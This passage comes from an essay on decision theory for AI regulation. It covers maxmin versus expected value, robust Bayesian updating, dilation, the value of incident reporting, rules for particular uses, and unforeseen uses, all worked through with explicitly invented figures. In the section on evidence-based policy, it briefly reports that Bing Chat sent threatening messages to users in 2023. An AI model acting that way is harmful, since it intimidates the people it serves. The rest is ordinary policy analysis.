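A regulator that prefers maxmin can still check which beliefs would justify the result. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, ran this check with four models that the European Central Bank uses for policy analysis. They found that fully insuring against the worst model moderately reduced expected performance. They also calculated priors that would make full insurance the best policy on average, and these put heavy weight on one model. The check is easy in the tier example, where the higher tier is best on average only for someone who thinks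 the probability of wide misuse is at least 21.7%. A regulator that imposes the higher tier should be able to say whether it believes this or is knowingly accepting a worse expected result for the sake of caution.

### What finding out is worth

The regulator may not have to choose a tier once and for all. If it could learn which model is true, it would use the standard tier under limited misuse and the higher tier under wide misuse. With the original weights, the expected value would be

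0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 39 = 89.4

This is 9.4 units more than the 80 it gets from the standard tier without that knowledge, so a perfectly reliable answer is worth up to 9.4 units. The same knowledge adds nothing for the narrow tool, because its p is already known to be 2%.

So even a regulator who goes by expected value has a reason to treat the two systems differently. This supports duties that produce evidence, such as testing or incident reports, rather than the full higher tier. A reporting duty might cost 2 or 3 units on average, against 14 for the higher tier.

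The value of information also depends on the weight given to wide misuse. It is 4.7 units at a weight of 5%, rises to 20.4 at the critical weight of 21.7%, and falls to 18.2 at 30%. Evidence is most valuable where the choice of tier is closest. It still has value between 5% and 20%, where the standard tier is the better choice under every prior, because a firm answer could change that choice.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a trial period of incident reporting produces an alarm with a probability of 80% if misuse is wide and 10% if it is limited. (These figures are invented as well.) The regulator moves the system to the higher tier only after an alarm. At the original weights, it gains 94 units in the 8% of cases where misuse is wide and the alarm sounds, and loses 26 units in the 9% of cases where the alarm is false:

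0.08 × 94 − 0.09 × 26 = 5.2

This trial is worth at least 1.3 units at every probability from 5% to 30%. A reporting duty that cost 1 unit would therefore pass the robustness test even though neither tier does, so people who disagree about the tier can still agree on the duty.

A report has value in this sense only if it can alter a decision, so the regulator must be free to change the tier afterwards. The evidence must also arrive before most of the harm, which is why gradual release helps and irreversible harm is a harder case.

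### Updating a whole range

A regulator with a range of priors can apply Bayes' rule to each one, which Giacomini and colleagues call prior-by-prior updating. In the reporting trial, an alarm is eight times as likely under wide misuse as under limited misuse, so the weights change as follows.

| Weight before the trial | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 47.1% | 2.4% |
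| 30% | 77.4% | 8.7% |

Either trial result settles the dispute over the tier. After an alarm, every updated estimate is above 21.7%, which favours the higher tier, and after a quiet trial every one is below it. Yet the alarm widens the range of estimates from 25 percentage points to nearly 48. Pericchi notes that ranges built around a best estimate become less precise when the data conflict with it. The wider range doesn't matter to the regulator here, because every estimate in it favours the same tier.

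Some theorists prefer a quicker method, which keeps only the prior under which the observed evidence was most likely. The regulator would keep only the 30% prior after an alarm and only the 5% prior after a trial without one. A single result would then end a disagreement among experts, which seems too much to rest on a test that gives a false alarm one time in ten.

More evidence usually brings estimates based on different priors closer together. A second, independent alarm would put the range at 77.1% to 96.5%. Lavine shows the same effect in forecasts of the next result in a series of yes-or-no trials. The analyst starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then lets those weights vary by up to a factor of two in either direction. With no data, the highest forecast of success is about 67%, compared with 50% under equal weights. After ten successes and ten failures, the highest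 forecast falls to 56%.

Bayesians often answer complaints about subjectivity by saying that priors "wash out", meaning that their influence disappears as evidence accumulates. But Stewart and Nielsen observe in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that the short run is often of more interest, as it surely is to a regulator assessing a product that is about to launch. Some differences between priors also never wash out. Giacomini and colleagues study economic models in which no amount of data revises one part of the prior. The same problem could arise with two models of AI misuse if they predicted the same incident reports for years and differed only in their predictions about a rare attack. The regulator could then collect plenty of evidence without narrowing its range of probability estimates for that attack.

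The most pessimistic prior doesn't always produce the highest forecast. In an example of Lavine's, the chance of an event in each period is 10%, 80% or 90%, with prior probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After one period without the event, the forecast for the next is 12.9%. If the analyst moves the 0.1 probability on the 80% rate to the 90% rate, the forecast falls to 12.2%, because a period without the event is stronger evidence against the higher rate. So a regulator can't find the top of the range just by trying the most pessimistic prior.

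### When any answer widens the range

Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, whatever the evidence shows. Statisticians call this dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) illustrates it with two tosses of a coin. Each toss on its own has a 50% chance of heads, but the second might always match the first, always differ from it, or do anything in between. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 50%. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

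The same thing can happen with tiers. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of wide misuse is exactly 10%. A survey will show which of three chatbot features people use most, and each is equally likely to come first. Nobody knows how the leading feature is related to misuse. Finding that translation leads would raise the probability to 30% if wide misuse happens only when translation leads, and lower it to 0 if wide misuse never happens when translation leads. The same is true of the other two features, so the regulator's estimate will widen from exactly 10% to a range of 0 to 30% whatever the survey finds.

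Before the survey, the regulator prefers the standard tier by 80 to 66. Afterwards, a regulator who uses maxmin prefers the higher tier by 60 to 50, and it can predict this before anyone has answered a question. By its present estimate, it would lose 14 units by switching, so it would give up some value to avoid a free survey. This conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a final decision. A regulator who uses minimax regret avoids this problem here, because the midpoint of the new range is 15% and the standard tier still wins.

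In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argues that dilation reveals uncertainty rather than creating it. The agreed 10% hid the fact that nobody knew how misuse and the survey's answers were related. This seems right. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that dilation can't occur across a range between two priors if the link has the same direction under both. The alarm in the reporting trial meets this condition, because everyone accepts that wide misuse makes an alarm more likely. A regulator should therefore ask what each possible result would indicate before it commissions a study.

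How well the remedy works depends on why the regulator has a range. Further work can make dilation fade if the range only reflects an unfinished attempt at a single estimate, but not if it fully describes what the regulator believes, because then there is no more precise estimate to reach. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advise robust Bayesians not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it.

### What a regulator could publish

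Giacomini and colleagues recommend that economists report robust results alongside the standard ones. A regulator could likewise publish its best estimate, the range of weights it considered, the tier it would choose at each end of that range, and the point at which the choice changes. Where people can't agree on a range in advance, Lavine suggests showing how the answers change as the range widens, so that readers can apply their own limits. For the general-purpose system, part of the report might look like this.

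| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the tiers are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on wide misuse | 10% | 21.7% |
| p under wide misuse | 15.5% | 33% |
| p under limited misuse | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Cost of the higher tier's duties if no harmful use spreads | 30 units | 16 units |

Each row changes one input and holds the others fixed, which can make a verdict look safer than it is. A weight of 15% and a p of 25% under wide misuse are each below their limits, but together they give an average p of about 4.2%, and the higher tier wins by about 62 to 58. The regulator therefore needs to vary the inputs together, across all the values it finds reasonable.

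Experts would have to supply the probability of harm under each model, the value of each tier with and without the harm, upper and lower limits for the weights, and the chance of each test result under each model. Pericchi cites Berger's requirements that a good class of priors be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable in problems with many unknowns. A range for one weight does well on all but the last. With ten models of misuse, experts would have to give limits for ten weights that must add up to 100%, which few people can do reliably.

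Limits are still easier to give than exact figures. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) quotes a passage in which Good held that people can judge which of two probabilities is larger but not the value of either. A regulator could ask experts whether wide misuse is less likely than drawing the only black ball from an urn of five. If they all say yes, the weight on wide misuse is below 20% and the standard tier is the better choice.

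Bonhomme (2019), in *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"*, warns that a worst case over a large class may tell the analyst nothing, which is a reason not to make the range very wide just to avoid accusations of bias. If the weight can be anything from 0 to 100%, the priors never all give the same tier. If experts won't say how likely an alarm is under either model, no number of alarms can change that. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, find a similar tension in much more general problems, where tight constraints on the probability of the data make the answers stable but prevent learning, and looser ones permit learning but make the answers brittle.

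A wide range of weights also doesn't cover a use that nobody has listed. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that robust Bayesian methods place many priors on the same fixed list of possibilities. They propose adding an unlabelled possibility and setting bounds on how bad it could be. In the tier example, a regulator could add a model in which some unlisted use is certain to spread and does the same damage as the listed one. The standard tier would remain the better choice until that model's weight reached about 1.8%. Nobody can say whether 1.8% is too high or too low, but publishing the figure would show how small a weight is enough to change the tier.

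The experts also have reasons to slant their answers. One expert who insists on a weight of 30% can prevent a robust verdict for the standard tier, and after an alarm, one who insists on a weight near zero can prevent a robust verdict for the higher tier. The regulator could collect the experts' limits before announcing the critical weight of 21.7%. It could also publish each expert's reasons, along with the verdict without that expert.

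## The case for acting on the best estimate and regulating particular uses

A range of weights shows how far a verdict depends on the estimate, but a regulator still needs a rule for choosing a tier. The traditional rule is to compare the tiers at the best estimate of p and ignore how little evidence supports it. This rule keeps the general-purpose system in the standard tier, and an ambiguity premium large enough to move the system out of that tier leaves society 14 units worse off on average.

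The expected loss from choosing the higher tier adds up over many decisions. Suppose a regulator faces 100 such systems, and whether misuse is wide for one has no bearing on the others. Choosing the standard tier every time then beats choosing the higher tier every time by a total of 1400 units on average, with a standard deviation of 360, so a regulator who always chose the higher tier would almost certainly do worse. This argument weakens if the same misuse model is true of every system, because the errors no longer cancel. Another argument against the premium applies even to a single decision.

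### The sure-thing principle

Savage's theory includes the sure-thing principle, an axiom about options that have the same result if some event doesn't happen. The choice between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. Suppose a chatbot may fail commercially within a month, and that both regulatory tiers would then be equally good for society. The principle implies that the regulator should choose a tier by considering only what happens if the chatbot survives.

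The option fEh gives the result of f if event E happens and the result of h if it doesn't. Stated exactly, the rule is that if fEh is better than gEh, then fEk must be better than gEk for any k. In Ellsberg's urn, E is the event that the ball isn't yellow, f is a bet on red and g is a bet on black. Many people break the rule by preferring f when yellow pays nothing but g when yellow pays $100.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains that the principle is equivalent to two habits that together make planning possible. One is consequentialism, or choosing only by what can still happen and ignoring past payments and missed chances. The other is dynamic consistency, or carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. A person who makes Ellsberg's choices has to give up at least part of one of these habits.

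### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), works through the examples, one of which applies to the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones.

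A player bets on red or black and wins $100 if the ball is either that colour or yellow. A player who follows maxmin and must bet in advance picks black. The chance of black or yellow is known to be 2/3, so that bet is worth $66.67. The chance of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3, so betting on red is worth only $33.33 under maxmin.

Suppose someone tells the player whether the ball is yellow before the player picks a colour. If it isn't, updating each prior puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the player switches to red and ends up with the bet on red or yellow, which looked worse at the start. A player who foresees this would pay up to $33.33 to avoid being told, which no player with a single prior would do.

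Theorists of ambiguity have proposed several ways to handle the switch, each with a cost.

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Make the plan without foreseeing the switch | The player may pay a fee and end up with a bet that was available free |
| Foresee the switch | The player may pay to avoid information |
| Keep to the plan | Money already spent can affect later choices |
| Allow only sets of priors that never cause a switch | The theory covers fewer attitudes to ambiguity |

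To illustrate the third response, suppose yellow pays nothing unless the player first spends $30 to make it pay $100. A player who spends the money plans to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow, and a player who doesn't spend it plans to bet on red. Once both learn that the ball isn't yellow, they have the same information and the same possible winnings, but they bet on different colours because one of them has already spent $30.

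The first player can justify keeping to the plan by discarding the priors that would cause a switch, here those that give black a chance below 1/6. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Their objection is strong in the case of a regulator, because an agency that used this method could reach different estimates of misuse depending on which tier it had planned to impose, and nobody would have reason to trust them.

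They also suggest why Ellsberg's choices feel right. In ordinary life, the person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it makes sense to be wary, and people carry the habit into experiments where nobody can rig the odds. AI regulation is more like ordinary life. A company may know more about its product than the regulator does, and attackers look for whatever the regulator has overlooked. But these are reasons to raise the estimate of p, and a regulator who has done so doesn't need to add an ambiguity premium as well.

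### The published replies

Siniscalchi replies that the player is paying for commitment, not ignorance. Hearing that the ball isn't yellow would make the player switch from the bet on black, so hearing nothing lets them commit to it. If the player could bind themselves to a plan, free information would never do harm, because they could plan to ignore it.

He then changes the game so that information is useful. The player must now choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins only on black. A player who first learns whether the ball is yellow can take the first bet if it is and the second if it isn't, which raises the guaranteed value from $33.33 to $66.67. A player who can't commit to this plan will switch to red as before and be no better or worse off than without the information.

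A regulator can often commit to its response before a test by publishing which tier each result will lead to. It can then avoid refusing evidence out of fear of its own reaction. But the commitment may be hard to keep. In the earlier example of the survey of chatbot features, the regulator would have to leave the system in the standard tier even though its own rule would now put it in the higher one.

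Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving is outside the smoker's control. They think people who fear their own way of reasoning have no such excuse, because those people can change how they reason. Siniscalchi doubts that anyone can separate legitimate urges from illegitimate ones, and says that theorists should accept preferences that survive careful reflection. This is a fair defence of an individual's tastes, but it helps a public agency less, because the agency is still deciding which rule to adopt and must justify it to other people.

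Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, thinks the usual argument misstates dynamic consistency. People plan for the news they expect, which may differ from the news a theorist assumes they will get. His example is an investor in a drug company running a trial. The investor knows there is a one-in-three chance of a regular cure rate but doesn't know the separate odds of a good or a bad one. A theorist may assume that the company will report only whether the result is bad, while the investor thinks it may also publish everything or nothing. The investor's original choice then covers several possible situations, and it need not match the choice the investor would make in any one of them.

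Hill proves that if the investor does expect exactly the report in the diagram, consistent beliefs must take a form that doesn't produce Ellsberg's choices. He concludes that ambiguity-averse people refuse information only when it would spoil other information they expected to receive. This defends the theory but restricts a cautious regulator with a fixed testing schedule, because its set of priors has to fit that schedule.

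Mukerji (2009) replies in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections don't apply to quite a few of the newer models of ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explicitly exclude minimax regret from their objections.

The reply that matters most for regulation is that acting on invented probabilities may not be rational. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from one virus but may cause others, and nobody knows either probability. The official could invent probabilities, obey every axiom and then have to explain the choice to bereaved parents. Gilboa and his coauthors don't think this would be rational. The axioms require beliefs to be consistent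 but not to be supported by evidence, so a person who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy them all.

Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that maxmin is perfectly rational either. They find the sure-thing principle appealing but think that people sometimes have to choose between consistency and honesty about what they know. The critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. The case for acting on the best estimate therefore depends on how well founded the estimate is. If the 10% weight on wide misuse comes from incident records and tested forecasts, giving up 14 units for extra caution is hard to defend. But if an official made up the weight to fill in the formula, the sure-thing principle gives little reason to trust the result.

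### Caution without ambiguity aversion

A regulator who rejects the premium may still have good reason to start cautiously. The original example covered one decision that nobody revisited. Suppose instead that its figures are for one year, the system will be in use for five, and the regulator learns after the first year which misuse model is right. The regulator can always relax the rules later, but it may not be able to tighten them. If the standard tier lets a company publish its model for download, for example, stricter duties in the second year won't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

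| Tier in year 1 | Can the regulator tighten the rules later? | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 80 | 357.6 | 437.6 |
| Higher | Not needed | 66 | 357.6 | 423.6 |
| Standard | No | 80 | 320 | 400 |

A regulator that can choose the right tier after the first year gets an average of 89.4 units in each later year, while one that must keep the standard tier gets 80. The regulator should start in the standard tier if it can tighten the rules later. Otherwise, starting in the higher tier is better by 23.6 units. The narrow tool belongs in the standard tier either way, so a regulator that considers only expected value can put the two systems in different tiers for the first year.

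Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this kind of argument about whether to develop natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Developers who wait can still build on a valley later, but they can't restore it once they have built on it, so keeping it has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

The argument supports a temporary higher tier rather than a permanent one. It is weaker for a hosted chatbot, because the company runs it on its own servers and can withdraw it. But withdrawal can't undo some harms, so a regulator could still justify a cautious start if a single serious misuse in the first year might kill many people.

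### Economic models of AI regulation

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this problem for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology might be able to cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors that use the technology suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is.

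Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should begin slowly and then speed up. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Damage continues every year in a sector that can't switch back, and faster growth makes the later damage larger, while adopting a year earlier brings only one extra year of gains. This result doesn't require ambiguity aversion, since the society in their model starts with one prior and updates it.

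In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but it generally can't produce the best path of adoption, because a tax high enough for a dangerous sector slows adoption too much in a safe one. The model therefore supports early caution but not a permanent uniform tier for general-purpose AI.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider developers whose algorithms may harm other people in ways that are hard to predict. They find that neither official approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best result for society. A developer that doesn't pay for harm to others has reason to take too many risks, even if a regulator later screens the product. Liability corrects that incentive, but a company can't pay for damage greater than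 its assets. They find that when tests are cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best result, even if the law limits what developers must pay.

Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that if regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI, slow adoption slows learning. This generally favours faster adoption, especially when society can reverse it.

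The five-year example assumed that the regulator would learn the truth under either tier. Suppose instead that the standard tier is irreversible and that a year in the higher tier has only some chance of revealing the right model. If the regulator learns nothing in that year, it moves the system to the standard tier anyway. Starting in the higher tier is then worthwhile only if the chance of learning is above about 37%. The chance could easily be lower than that if the higher tier keeps the product away from nearly everyone, but it might be high enough if the tier allows wide use and requires incident reports.

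These models show that timing depends on whether companies or governments can undo a release, how the evidence arrives, and who pays for the damage. None of them measures the danger from real AI systems.

### Rules for particular uses

Many regulators and legal scholars reach a similar position without the mathematics, arguing that risk arises when somebody uses a system in a particular setting, so rules should apply to that use. The best estimate for a chatbot as a whole averages over holiday planning and medical advice, and a single risk tier imposes the same duties on both.

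In the example, suppose that dangerous uses account for a tenth of the general-purpose system's value, and that applying the higher tier's duties only to those uses would reduce their cost from 30 units to 3. (These figures are also invented.) If the duties covered all of the danger, regulating only those uses would be worth 97 − 200p, or 93 at the best estimate, compared with 80 for the standard tier and 66 for the higher one.

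Use rules are better than the standard tier if they cover at least about 19% of the danger. But if the wide misuse model is right, they must cover more than 78% to be better than the higher tier. The case for them depends on how much of the danger comes from uses that regulators can identify and control.

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares general-purpose AI to a knife. A kitchen knife can dice a tomato, open a parcel or injure someone, and society has never tried to control all of this with one law. Airports keep knives out of aircraft cabins, governments license surgeons, hospitals count their instruments after an operation, and youth camps set age limits. An AI model's risks also depend on how it is used. A restaurant can safely use a model to take orders, but a customer who asks the same model about a dangerous allergy could die from a wrong answer.

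They make this comparison but still want more than rules for particular uses. They call general-purpose AI a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades, and they think no regulator could list all of its uses or tell developers exactly how to build it. They therefore prefer management-based regulation, which requires each developer to study how people might use its product, write a plan for managing the risks, and keep revising the plan under outside audit. These duties apply before anyone has chosen a use. Many governments likewise restrict switchblades, whatever the owner plans to do with them.

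Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, that risk management can't prevent harm that nobody could have foreseen. Since some harm is inevitable as society learns, Howell recommends rules for specific uses, ways to compensate victims, and possibly insurance. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) adds that current frameworks grew out of caution about older AI systems that analyse large data sets, and that they fit language models badly.

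This is a good objection to treating a long checklist as protection against unknown harms. But such harms are also a problem for rules about specific uses, because a regulator can't write a rule for a use it hasn't thought of. Compensation partly solves this problem, since a court can award it for an accident it didn't foresee. That works for harms such as a bad legal document or a lost job, but not when the damage exceeds what the company and its insurer can pay. Insurers also have to set premiums without knowing the odds.

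Wang and colleagues also object that companies can redesign products to escape rules about a technology. The European Union regulated crops that breeders had altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. A rule about food safety would have covered both methods. In AI, a compute threshold can likewise miss a system that spreads false information but needs little computing power, and cover a climate model that needs a lot.

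Supporters of regulating uses accept a technical rule as an exception if rules about uses are impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the technical rule's benefits exceed its costs. They think catastrophic misuse of general-purpose AI may qualify, because waiting for the harm could mean acting too late.

### Harms that no sectoral regulator covers

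Rules for particular uses work best when an institution that regulators already oversee stands between the AI system and the person it could harm. An employment regulator can inspect a company that ranks job applicants, and a medical regulator can inspect a hospital. But nobody licenses a person who asks a chatbot at home for help with a weapon. The weapon is already illegal, and another law about using AI won't deter someone willing to break the first one. The developer may be the only law-abiding party able to intervene before the attack.

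Other harms involve no crime and belong to no obvious sector. Coglianese and Crum mention language models on social media that contribute to self-harm among teenagers, and people who form digital friendships with AI systems. A medical regulator may have no authority over a product that nobody sells as treatment. A government could give the job to a new regulator of AI companions, but only after someone recognised the use as a problem.

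Wang and colleagues' partial answer is to look at all the steps that lead to a harm. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a laboratory as well as instructions. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and enforce laboratory security, and these controls work whichever AI model supplied the instructions. They work less well if someone uses AI to find a route that needs only unrestricted materials. They also help much less against a cyberattack, because the attacker may need only a computer and a network connection.

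Rules about uses and rules about technology can work together, as in the case of sexual deepfakes. The law can punish people who make or share them and require websites to take them down. But the harm is immediate, and software can produce the images cheaply and in large numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that requiring image generators to have built-in filters may also be justified, although users have so far got around the filters.

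### Evidence first?

Policymakers who intend to act on the best estimate can end up waiting for a better one. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting, because governments often need regulation to obtain the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn much from the episode.

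The evidence can also be biased. Researchers find it easier to measure whether a model makes openly hateful statements than whether it subtly associates some groups with worse traits. Technology companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. And a clean record is weak evidence that no disaster will happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. If such biases hide harm more often than they exaggerate it, the regulator's best estimate of p is too low. The remedy is to correct the estimate, which even someone who follows Savage would accept.

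Companies may have reason not to investigate risks, because a developer that never investigates has less to disclose. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against recording dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the documents in court. Liability alone can make companies more reluctant to investigate, so they may also need a duty to investigate and keep records.

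"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that requires nutrition labels concerns process. Weak evidence may justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner. The paper lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments, reports on how people use a system after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Its comparison of seven jurisdictions in February 2025 found that the EU had fully adopted nine of these measures and the United States had fully adopted one. American states, including California and New York, have passed laws since then.

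Most of these duties fall on developers of advanced models before anyone knows what people will use the models for. They resemble a higher tier for general-purpose AI, but they are based on the value of the evidence, not a dislike of ambiguity. As in the earlier trial of incident reporting, people who disagree about the tier can still agree on such a duty if the burden is small enough.

Casper and colleagues treat the burden as small, describing the extra paperwork from registering too many models as practically negligible. This is plausible for registration but less so for an independent risk assessment, which takes expert time and may delay a release. A regulator who goes by expected value would have to estimate the burden of each duty separately, and might require registration from many developers but outside assessments from only a few.

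Developers may also fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Supporters can reply that officials would add rules only after reading the reports and finding them persuasive. This is a good answer if the officials are equally willing to relax the rules when the reports show little harm.

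## How much is really unknown about the uses

People who call a chatbot's uses unknown may mean that nobody has thought of some of them, that nobody can predict how common they will become, or that they are already happening and nobody has counted them. Each problem calls for a different response. If employers already use a chatbot to rank job applicants, a regulator can ask them about it, and putting the chatbot in a stricter risk tier is a poor substitute for collecting those figures. Past figures help less with uses that may suddenly spread. Nobody can count or forecast a use that nobody has thought of, so the regulator needs a way to decide without a complete list.

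### Why the rules need a list

Expected value, maxmin, the smooth rule, robust Bayesian analysis and minimax regret treat probabilities differently, but each starts from a list of everything that might happen, so none gives any weight to a misuse nobody has imagined. New evidence doesn't fix this, because standard learning works by exclusion, as Grant and Quiggin (2012) explain in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*. Each observation rules out some possibilities, and Bayes' rule spreads their probability over the rest without adding new ones.

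Dominitz and Manski give an example from economics. To explain why the US Federal Reserve was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s, Cogley and Sargent modelled it as weighing three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. They gave two of the theories a starting probability of 1% each because nobody had developed them by 1960, but for the same reason no central banker could have assigned them that probability at the time.

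People can still know that their lists are incomplete, though this is hard to express in a formal theory. In Grant and Quiggin's model, a player believes something if it is true in every course of events the player has in mind. Those courses of events include only things the player is aware of, so no player can believe that they are unaware of anything.

Their solution is to let players reason from experience. A claim has inductive support if a player has found it true in the past and has never found it false. A player who discovers a new use learns that their earlier list was incomplete, and they can never learn that a list was complete. A single discovery is therefore enough to support the claim that their list is incomplete. A regulator that sees every company overlook uses that its rivals have found should also suspect that it has overlooked some itself.

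This argument is too broad by itself, since it applies to a toaster as well as a chatbot. Grant and Quiggin therefore add a "small world" principle, under which people may assume that they know everything relevant if what can still happen is simple enough. A program that reads loan applications and returns a score might pass that test, but a chatbot that can write and run other programs would not. Generality therefore matters under this principle, whereas only the spread of probabilities mattered under maxmin. But the theory doesn't specify how simple the possibilities must be, and Grant and Quiggin accept that people who follow the principle will still sometimes be surprised.

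### Precaution with a fallback

*Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), a companion paper by the same economists, considers a regulator who must approve or reject a project whose known benefits exceed its known damage. A study would reveal any severe hazard the regulator has overlooked. But the regulator calculates that the study would waste money, because no hazard the regulator already knows about could change the decision. A regulator who trusts this calculation approves the project without looking further.

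Grant and Quiggin compare this with two precautionary rules. When a safe alternative exists, the strong rule excludes any plan that could lead to an unpleasant surprise. It rejects the project but also the study, because the study might find a hazard, and the regulator would then have paid for the study and gained nothing. They consider this rule too conservative. Their modified rule allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss.

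Suppose, using invented figures, that a limited release of a chatbot gains 8 units if nothing unexpected happens and loses 2 if something does and the company withdraws it. The limited release is then better than keeping the chatbot off the market as long as the chance of a bad surprise is below 80%. Grant and Quiggin require the gain to exceed the capped loss, which makes a limited release better whenever that chance is below 50%. Only an outsider who knew every possibility could do this calculation, so the regulator has to judge the rule by how well it has worked in similar cases.

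Grant and Quiggin interpret precaution as a burden of proof when a company proposes a project and a regulator decides on it. The company must show that it has considered possible surprises, or that they would do little damage. A default rule for general-purpose AI works in much the same way, but the burden would be harder to meet than in their model, where one study reveals every hazard. No study of a general-purpose system can do that. A regulator that demanded proof that no unlisted harmful use exists would never let a product out of the higher tier. It could more reasonably demand a diligent search and a working fallback.

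### Putting a value on "none of the above"

Economists have also tried to include unknown possibilities in the calculation. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe how a person's beliefs should change after discovering a new possibility. The person should reduce the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion, so their relative likelihoods stay the same. If a newly discovered kind of misuse gets a probability of 5%, the probabilities of limited and wide misuse fall from 90% and 10% to 85.5% and 9.5%, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

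In that theory, people never expect another discovery, however many they have already made. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) therefore add an outcome called "none of the above", with its own probability and value. Their example is a choice between two medicines. Doctors have used the older one for years without finding side effects, while the newer one works better in tests but may have side effects nobody has foreseen.

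Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 60% of the time. The new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% of the time and does something unforeseen in the remaining 10%. Which medicine is better depends on the value assigned to the unforeseen effect, and the new one is better if that value is above −100. In the theory, a low value expresses fear of the unknown and a high one expresses excitement, and people are free to feel either. That may describe a patient well, but a regulator who puts a product in the higher tier should have a reason to expect unforeseen uses to be harmful.

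Discoveries also don't always reduce what remains unknown. Karni and Vierø point out that explorers who mapped new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure opened up new questions. In their theory, a person's sense of ignorance can shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery. So a longer list of known uses doesn't prove that a regulator is close to knowing them all.

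In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the decision maker estimates how likely each action is to produce evidence that none of their current theories can explain, and how good or bad it would be to have to abandon those theories. They don't try to describe what they would believe afterwards. A regulator could estimate that likelihood partly by counting how many recent incident reports described a use that nobody had listed at the time.

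### The residual state

Dominitz and Manski start with all the states of the world that the decision maker can name and add one unnamed "residual state" for everything else. Each state, including the residual one, gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how far it belongs among the possibilities worth considering. In ordinary decision theory, the degree can only be 0 or 1, and the residual state always gets 0.

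Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to add up to one, so a regulator can take the residual state more seriously without taking any named state less seriously. George Shackle wanted a measure of belief to have this property. But nobody has yet explained what a membership of 0.1 means in practice. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision makers find the idea useful.

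Dominitz and Manski multiply each option's value in a state by that state's membership, then apply a familiar decision rule. This works badly with the rule that ranks options only by their worst state, because multiplying a good result by a low membership brings it close to zero, so a state that hardly counts can become the worst one. They therefore keep only two rules, adding up the weighted values and minimax regret. With a finite total membership and no residual state, adding up gives the same choices as ordinary expected value. Minimax regret generally gives different choices once memberships differ.

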